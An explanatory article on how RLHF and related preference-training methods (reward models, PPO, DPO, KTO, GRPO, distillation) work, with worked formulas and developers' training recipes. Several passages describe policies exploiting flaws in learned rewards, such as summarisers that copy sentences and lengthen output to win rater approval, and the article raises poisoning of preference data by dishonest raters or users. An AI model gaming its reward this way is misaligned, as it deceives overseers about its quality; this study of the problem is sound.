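# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models: how it shapes behaviour and how it can be attacked

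## What RLHF is and where it comes in a language model's training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. With a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, people mostly compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Training then makes answers like it more likely. RLHF comes late in a model's training, after the model has learned to write from a very large body of text and has usually been trained on example answers.

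### Text to predict, answers to copy, answers to compare

Training starts with pretraining on plain text. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, credits this stage with the model's general linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to treat a request differently from any other opening text.

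Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training objective as pretraining, but on different text. People, or other models, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

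In RLHF, raters paid by the developer choose between several of the language model's own answers. A second model, the reward model, trains on those choices until it can give any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, their general word for a rule that gives each possible action (here, each answer) a probability.

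A request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old shows the difference. Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, gave this example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3, a base model, might go off into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting what would come next "if this was text on a random webpage", and a web page containing that request could well be a list of similar assignments. An SFT model was trained on requests followed by answers, so it might reply, to invent an example, that in July 1969 NASA's Apollo 11 mission put two astronauts on the lunar surface. That is true but not useful to a six-year-old. A rater who saw it beside a simpler version would probably pick the simpler one, and after training on many such choices the policy tends to give simpler answers too. InstructGPT's actual answer began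 "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". An SFT model trained on good enough examples might have produced the simple version without any comparisons, so only experiments can show how much each stage adds.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the output of a base model with that of a model trained from it. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model with SFT, preference training and further reinforcement learning, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The base model could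 already name the president, which fits the view in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities already present, since for InstructGPT it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining did.

### Why ask people to compare

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to simulated robots. It is hard to demonstrate a backflip for a body with many joints and a non-human shape, but people can watch two clips and say which looks more like one. Writing the goal as a formula is also hard. A formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

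The same problem arises with text. Liu and colleagues point out that politeness, tone and harmlessness have no single correct response for a model to copy, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Scoring text by fixed rules also works poorly. Researchers on summarisation had long used ROUGE, a formula that measures the overlap between a machine's summary and a human's, although critics had shown that its scores correlate poorly with human judgement.

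Copying examples also has faults, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three. First, the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so an invented fact and an unusual synonym both count only as departures from the example. Second, the model has to give probability to every example in the set, including the bad ones. Third, the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use, where one odd sentence can lead it to write text unlike any of the examples. SFT cannot correct this third fault because it never shows the model which of its own answers are bad. Comparisons provide that evidence, since the rejected answer came from the model or a closely related one. Lambert adds that SFT adjusts the model one token at a time towards a particular text, while RLHF judges the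 response as a whole.

OpenAI (2022), the post that introduced ChatGPT, describes a subtler problem with written examples: the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the example knows. If the writer confidently states a date that the model never learned, the model may learn only to sound confident. Having raters compare answers does not solve this, because a rater who cannot check an answer will reward the one that looks right. The same post acknowledges that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" at the time.

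Raters compare answers because marks out of ten proved unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried marks first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but two careful raters would use the scale differently, scores bunched around 7 and 8, and everyone's standards drifted as the model's writing changed. Comparisons avoid the problem of a drifting scale, but they are still noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

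All this makes a good case for training on comparisons, but it doesn't prove that comparisons work better than training on examples for the same money. The team behind the 2020 work never tested spending a similar budget on high-quality examples and training on those, because of the cost, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

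Researchers were training machines on human ratings before they applied the method to language models. Christiano and colleagues cite such work from 2011 onwards, most of it on small problems, and in 2017 they extended it to larger ones. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, typically taking three to five seconds to choose. The team trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to maximise the reward it predicted. With feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, the policy learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without ever receiving the score. About an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team also had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, because otherwise the policy exploited weaknesses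 in the learned reward.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Changing the model's style took few labels. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred its cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations to the original model's in more than 85% of cases. Summarising went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on posts from the forum Reddit and 98% of the time on news articles. Yet raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and raters could quickly check that a copied sentence appeared in the source. The researchers thought the model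 had learned to copy because raters relied on this shortcut, and that they had failed to notice because the labels came in too fast to check.

Stiennon and colleagues, from the same company, returned to summarization in 2020 and put much of their effort into the raters. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the raters in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often raters and researchers agreed. This time raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained with SFT alone. Raters still tended to like longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the longest length allowed. For the largest model, correcting for length lowered its score against the human summaries from 70% to 65%, so length explained less than half of the gain.

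In January 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to the wide range of requests customers might make. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's service, and the ranking stage covered 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, and it became the default model on the service. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with the same method apart from slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot.

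### Two relatives and a loose name

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater and picks the better of two answers, sometimes using a written list of principles. This makes labels far cheaper, but any bias in the judging model passes into training.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, so no judgement of preference is needed. RLVR works only where such a check exists, which is why Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to RLHF and not a replacement.

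Writers use "RLHF" loosely. In the strict sense, used by Ouyang and colleagues, it means training a reward model on human comparisons, then applying reinforcement learning against that reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later method, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook still covers DPO under the RLHF title. Liu and colleagues also include it in RLHF as a "one-stage" method, though they sometimes treat RLHF and DPO as competing methods with different statistical strengths. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 much of the interest in post-training (everything that happens to a model after pretraining) went under the name of RLHF. "Preference training" is a safer term for the whole family, with "classic RLHF" for the version that has a reward model. The distinction matters when reading results,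 because an "RLHF model" may differ from its comparison model only in the preference stage in one paper, and by the entire course of post-training in another.

### What to ask of it, and what could answer

Training a model on people's preferences can change its behaviour in both intended and unintended ways. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". The reward model only estimates what that group likes. In the summarisation work, training the policy too hard for a high score eventually made the summaries worse.

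The other question, about security, is how much of the data a dishonest contributor would need to control and what they could achieve with it. An accident in 2019 shows what is at stake. While tidying their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever raters liked least. Because the bug also reversed the penalty that normally keeps the model close to ordinary language, the output was fluent text instead of gibberish. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep, so nobody noticed until the run had finished. An outsider cannot normally change the reward code, but false data could come from raters, from outside suppliers of datasets, or from users who send in feedback, as OpenAI invited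 them to do when it launched ChatGPT.

Several kinds of evidence show how RLHF shapes behaviour and how it can be attacked. Developers' reports are the best source for which stages a company ran and in what order, though companies rarely isolate the effect of one stage. Theorists can derive what a perfect optimiser would do under stated assumptions, but a real training run may not meet them. Training experiments come closest to showing cause, because researchers can build two models that differ in a single stage, though these models are usually smaller than commercial ones. Tests of finished products measure systems that people actually use, but it is hard to identify which stage produced the behaviour. Studies of raters can reveal a bias in the labels before any model has trained on them. Poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant dishonest labels, measure what an attacker with a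 given share of the data could achieve, but don't show whether anyone has tried. Incidents in deployed systems prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, although the public often has only the developer's account of the cause.

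## How the training works, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training method in enough detail to follow each stage, including its formulas and settings. OpenAI says the models it deployed used a slightly different method, but later methods build on the published version and mostly change one part of it.

### What the raters produced

The team hired its raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and they graded the candidate's own replies to sensitive requests.

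The training set for SFT contained 12,725 prompts. Raters wrote 11,295 of them because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The raters also wrote the example answers, which averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts.

The ranking stage used 33,207 prompts, about four in five of them from customers. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine of the models' answers. Raters could mark ties, but the team dropped these before training. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 customer prompts, which needed no human labels.

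When the raters ranked answers to train the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the finished model, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training makes smaller. For SFT it is the negative log-probability of the example answer:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

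Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and π is the model's probability for that token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The InstructGPT team trained its SFT model for 16 passes over the examples. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, which is the usual sign of memorising. But raters preferred the answers from later versions, and the reward model scored them higher, so the team used the reward model's score to pick the final SFT model. Human comparisons therefore influenced even the SFT baseline.

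### From rankings to a score

A ranking says which answer is better but gives no scores. To get scores from it, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

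P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the simple reply to the six-year-old's question about the Moon landing scores 1.2 and the detailed one scores 0.4, the model predicts from the gap of 0.8 that 69% of raters will choose the simple reply. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%.

The reward model trains to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater preferred a, the loss is:

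reward model loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater picks the simple reply, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater picks the detailed one. Picking the detailed reply also changes the scores more than twice as much. Over many pairs, the scores settle at values that make the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions, so, as Liu and colleagues put it, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose the zero point themselves, and shifted the scores so that the raters' example answers averaged 0.

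The formula also makes the strong assumption that one scale fits all raters and all answers. If 69% prefer a to b and 69% prefer b to c, the gaps add up to 1.6, so the formula implies that 83% prefer a to c. Real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, so their choices may not add up this way.

The team built the reward model from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters by replacing its output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single number. They used this same reward model for policies of every size. A version with 175 billion parameters sometimes fitted the data better, but its training was unstable and it needed far more computing power to run.

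One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once and averaging their losses. This saved computation too, because the model read each answer only once. In a test with the raters split into five groups, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for a better score.

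### The objective and its penalty

The policy now trains for a high score, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is taken over prompts x and the policy's answers y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

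*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy might end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. For InstructGPT, the stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

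InstructGPT used β = 0.02, which keeps the penalty small. If the policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the reference model does, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.19, roughly a quarter of the gap between the two Moon replies. Ziegler and colleagues had used either a fixed β or one that they adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level.

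### One PPO update

A developer cannot optimise this objective in the way that SFT reduces its loss, because the policy picks each token by a random draw, and calculus cannot show how the score would change if a draw had come out slightly differently. Reinforcement learning instead tries outputs and uses their rewards to adjust the policy. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, from the web edition of the textbook, reduces this family of methods to a product of two quantities: the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

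InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). One round of training went as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of customer prompts, 512 answers in all, drawing each token according to its current probabilities.

2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished answer and gives the pair one score.

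3. The training program goes through the answer token by token, compares the token's log-probability under the policy with its log-probability under the reference model, and subtracts β times the difference. These small charges add up to the penalty on the whole answer, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

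4. A further network, the value function, predicts at each point in the answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, in the simplest version, the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. If the value function predicted 0.5 and the rest of the answer earned 0.9, the advantage is +0.4. The value function then trains on the same results, so that its predictions improve.

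5. The program changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

The limit is PPO's main contribution. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of:

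min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function raises any ρ below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ρ above 1.2 to 1.2. With A = +0.4, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. With A = −0.4, lowering the probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an earlier update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. The objective then uses the unclipped term, so the next update can correct the mistake.

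InstructGPT's training process split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and updated the policy after each part. By the last part, the policy had changed seven times since generating the answers, and the clip limited how much answers from the older version could change it further. Training used 256,000 answers in total, or 500 batches and about eight answers per prompt.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy gave an average of at most 0.74.

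The clip is easy to confuse with the β penalty in the RLHF objective. The clip limits how far each step moves the policy from its latest version, but 500 small steps can still add up to a large change. The β penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the SFT model, however many steps it took.

PPO takes a lot of memory and computation because it uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT, two of these had 175 billion parameters and two had 6 billion. The policy must also generate new answers throughout training, which is slow.

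### Mixing pretraining text back in

PPO on customer prompts made the model worse at some standard language tests. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to the reinforcement learning stage and called the result PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this version. Its full objective is:

maximise: average over policy answers of ( r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) + γ × average over pretraining passages s of log π(s)

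The last term is the pretraining objective again, with a weight of γ = 27.8. For every answer the policy wrote, the team drew eight passages from GPT-3's original training data. At each step, the program computed one set of changes from the scored answers and another from the passages, then updated the model with their sum.

All three kinds of training therefore acted on the model at once. The raters' comparisons came in through r, and the web text through the γ term. The example answers had no term of their own, but the policy started as a copy of the model trained on them, and the penalty measured how far the policy had moved from that model.

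OpenAI reported that mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising β. This is probably because the β penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't require.

The team started reinforcement learning from a different SFT model than the one it used as a baseline. The starting model was trained on two passes through the example answers, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, while the baseline was trained on 16 passes with no pretraining text. Comparing InstructGPT with its SFT baseline therefore measures slightly more than the effect of the raters' rankings.

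### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. Researchers knew this before RLHF reached language models, and the derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, is short. Take one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is a sum over every possible answer:

Σ π(y) × ( r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) )

Dividing by −β turns the problem from maximising into minimising:

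Σ π(y) × ( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β )

Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by whatever total Z makes them sum to 1:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π_opt(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the sum above turns it into:

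KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z

Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so the policy cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The best possible policy is therefore π_opt.

Suppose the SFT model gives the detailed Moon reply 90% of the time, the simple one 10% of the time, and no other replies. The scores are still 0.4 for the detailed reply and 1.2 for the simple one. With β = 0.4, the solution gives the simple reply 45% of the time. Halving β to 0.2 raises that to 86%, and at InstructGPT's 0.02 the detailed reply almost never appears.

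Nobody can compute the solution directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. PPO instead searches for it by trial and error, and is not guaranteed to find it.

### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

DPO uses the solution in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that if the ideal policy follows from the reward, then the reward can also be read off from the ideal policy. Rearranging the formula for π_opt gives:

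r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Z term looks like an obstacle, since nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π_opt(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π_opt(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) )

This predicts the raters' choices from the policy's probabilities alone. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt and adjusts it until it predicts the choices in the data as well as possible. For a pair in which the rater preferred a, the loss is:

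DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) )

The Moon example confirms this. With β = 0.4, the ideal policy raised the probability of the simple reply from 10% to 45% and lowered that of the detailed one from 90% to 55%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying their difference, 2, by β gives 0.8, the original gap in scores, so the formula again predicts that 69% of raters prefer the simple reply.

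Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change depends on how wrong the policy's implied ranking is. If the policy already favours the preferred answer much more than the reference model does, the change is small. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

To run DPO, a developer needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of preference pairs. Ideally, the answers in the file came from the reference model. If they came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

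The derivation shows that PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution if the Bradley-Terry model is right and the data and models are good enough, but it does not show that two real training runs will produce the same result. In PPO, the reward model scores new answers that no rater has seen. The policy can learn something new from accurate scores, but inaccurate ones can mislead it. DPO learns only from the answers in the preference dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can work better when data are scarce or the assumptions are wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy itself can represent the raters' preferences well.

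### KTO, GRPO and best-of-n

Preference pairs are scarcer than simple approval or disapproval, such as a user's thumbs-up. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily.

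KTO keeps DPO's idea that a policy implies a reward. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies the method to factual accuracy, writes this as u(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The reference point z is the average of u over the policy's possible answers, which is the KL divergence. The losses are then:

desirable answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(u(y) − z)))

undesirable answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − u(y))))

Training pushes desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. The two weights, λ_D and λ_U, let a developer penalise missing a good answer more or less heavily than tolerating a bad one. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single labelled answers, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. They argued that the right loss depends on the setting, and did not conclude that KTO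 is best in general.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) changes a different part of the recipe, the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save computing resources. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward takes over the job of predicting what to expect:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

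Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem four times, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.25, and the advantage is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not identify which step went wrong. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The update uses the same clipping as PPO.

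The rewards can come from a reward model or a checking program, so GRPO works for both RLHF and RLVR. Papers differ in whether they include the KL penalty. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model to play the board game Go, includes it as a separate term in the objective. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with software tools, omits it and uses rewards from a rule-based checker. An exact check weakens one reason for the penalty, because there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

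Best-of-n is the simplest method. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being excellent and the reward model scores excellent answers highest, best-of-16 will produce an excellent answer 81% of the time. Used on its own, best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but each reply takes roughly n times as much computation.

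To make the gain permanent, a developer can collect the winning answers for many prompts, train the model on them with the SFT loss, and repeat the process with the improved model. This is simpler than PPO, but the model learns almost nothing from the losing answers because they are left out of the training data. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) uses a variant in which a person writes a comment on the model's first attempt. The model then produces several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comment, and the model trains on the chosen revisions.

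The choice of method also decides which human contributions can change the model, whether or not they are honest.

| Method | Data it needs | Does it train on the model's fresh answers? | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | No | In writing or choosing the examples |
| Classic RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Yes | In the comparisons behind the reward model |
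| PPO-ptx | The same, plus pretraining text | Yes, alongside the pretraining text | In the comparisons behind the reward model |
| DPO | Preference pairs | No, in its original form | In the comparisons, which go straight into the policy's loss |
| KTO | Single answers with a good or bad label | No, in its original form | In the labels, which go straight into the policy's loss |
| GRPO | Prompts, with a reward model or a checking program | Yes | In the comparisons behind the reward model, or in choosing the problems and writing the check |
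| Best-of-n with retraining | Prompts and a way to score answers | Yes, but only on the winners | In the comparisons behind the scores, or in written comments |

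## What developers' reports show about combining the stages

InstructGPT went through SFT, reward modelling and PPO once each. Developers have since repeated the stages, changed their order and put other kinds of training between them. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own technical reports. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces these from 2022 to June 2026. In the reports, developers disclose much less about how many human labels they bought and what they told the raters than about the training stages.

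### Repeated rounds, then checkable rewards

Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) started with SFT, followed by several rounds of RLHF. In each round, Meta sampled many answers, trained the model on the highest-scoring ones (rejection sampling, or best-of-n with retraining), and then ran PPO. Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which let the developer decide when safety comes first. With a single score, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can score well despite the danger.

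In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert counts five rounds of training for Llama 2 and gives two practical reasons for them: vendors deliver labels in batches, and small training runs reveal problems early. The labels also go out of date. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. After a round of training, the old comparisons may cover mistakes that the model has stopped making and miss new ones.

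Meta post-trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds and dropped PPO. In each round, it trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, kept those the reward model scored highest, used them for SFT and finished with DPO. The reward model was used only to select answers, so preferences influenced Llama 3 through the choice of SFT examples and the DPO loss. Thomas Scialom, who led this work, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences rather than more written examples, according to Interconnects.

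The Allen Institute for AI reduced the sequence to a single pass of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR for Tülu 3 (November 2024). It coined the term RLVR for this model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made checkable rewards the main part of training for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to the base model without SFT, and used it to give the full model its initial reasoning habits. R1 went through SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on selected answers of its own, and finally a more general stage of reinforcement learning. Comparing R1 with its base model would therefore reveal little about the effects of human feedback, because it accounted for at most a small part of the difference between them.

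### Language models in place of raters

As developers added stages, they also replaced some of the human raters with models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the best-known method for this, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first phase, a model answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies, criticises each reply against a written principle and rewrites it. The rewritten replies become SFT examples. In the second phase, RLAIF, a model uses the written principles to choose between answers, and its choices train a reward model, as in classic RLHF.

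In Anthropic's original version, models labelled the pairs for harmlessness, while people still labelled those for helpfulness. People influenced harmlessness by writing the principles, a short document that anyone can read, instead of by making tens of thousands of separate choices. Their influence also depended on how the judging model interpreted the principles.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simpler form that DeepSeek used for an earlier model. DeepSeek-V3 itself judged answers to open-ended questions, and the team combined several of its judgments by vote. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, it scored 87.0% with one judgment and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. Voting reduces random error but can't remove a bias that all six judgments share, such as a preference for long answers.

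The leading companies have not made public how far they have gone in this direction. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The open reports of 2026 give more detail, but by then many developers had changed how they combined the stages.

### Many teachers, one student

As developers added more kinds of task, training on all of them together became harder. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) found that training on 21 task environments at once gave steady gains, while training on one alone badly damaged performance on the others. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reported that Nvidia was now using so many environments that each supplied only a few examples per batch, which weakened what the model learned from each.

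Xiaomi had described a way round this in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer starts with SFT, then trains separate copies of the model as specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, search or safety. These are the teachers. Finally a single student model writes its own answers, and for each prompt the relevant teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every token the student chose. The advantage of a token is:

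advantage = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher would have given it 0.30, the advantage is +1.10 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.02, the advantage is −1.61. A reward model gives a 100-token answer a single score, whereas the teacher scores each token. The method minimises KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher), averaged over the student's answers. The penalty in RLHF uses the same measure to keep the policy near its starting point, but this method uses it to move the student towards the teacher.

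This also explains how a stage with no raters and no reward model can still pass on human preferences. Suppose that one teacher reached the ideal RLHF solution, which real teachers only approximate, and that the student is still identical to the reference model from which that teacher started. From the formula for π_opt, the advantages over a whole answer then add up to r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), which is the old reward, rescaled and shifted by the same amount for every answer to the prompt. The student therefore learns indirectly from that reward, including any mistakes the reward model made.

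Xiaomi's results are mostly favourable. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above its teacher's 93.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it reached 45.4%, below the best teacher's 51.7%. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, the best teacher was the student's own starting version. After the merger, the score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

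The teachers also have to resemble the student. *MOPD* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a smaller model, training went smoothly when the teachers shared the student's origin. With outside teachers, training became unstable, and one run collapsed around step 18. Nvidia had similar trouble with teachers trained on different SFT data, and solved it by first running light SFT on the student with data like the teachers'.

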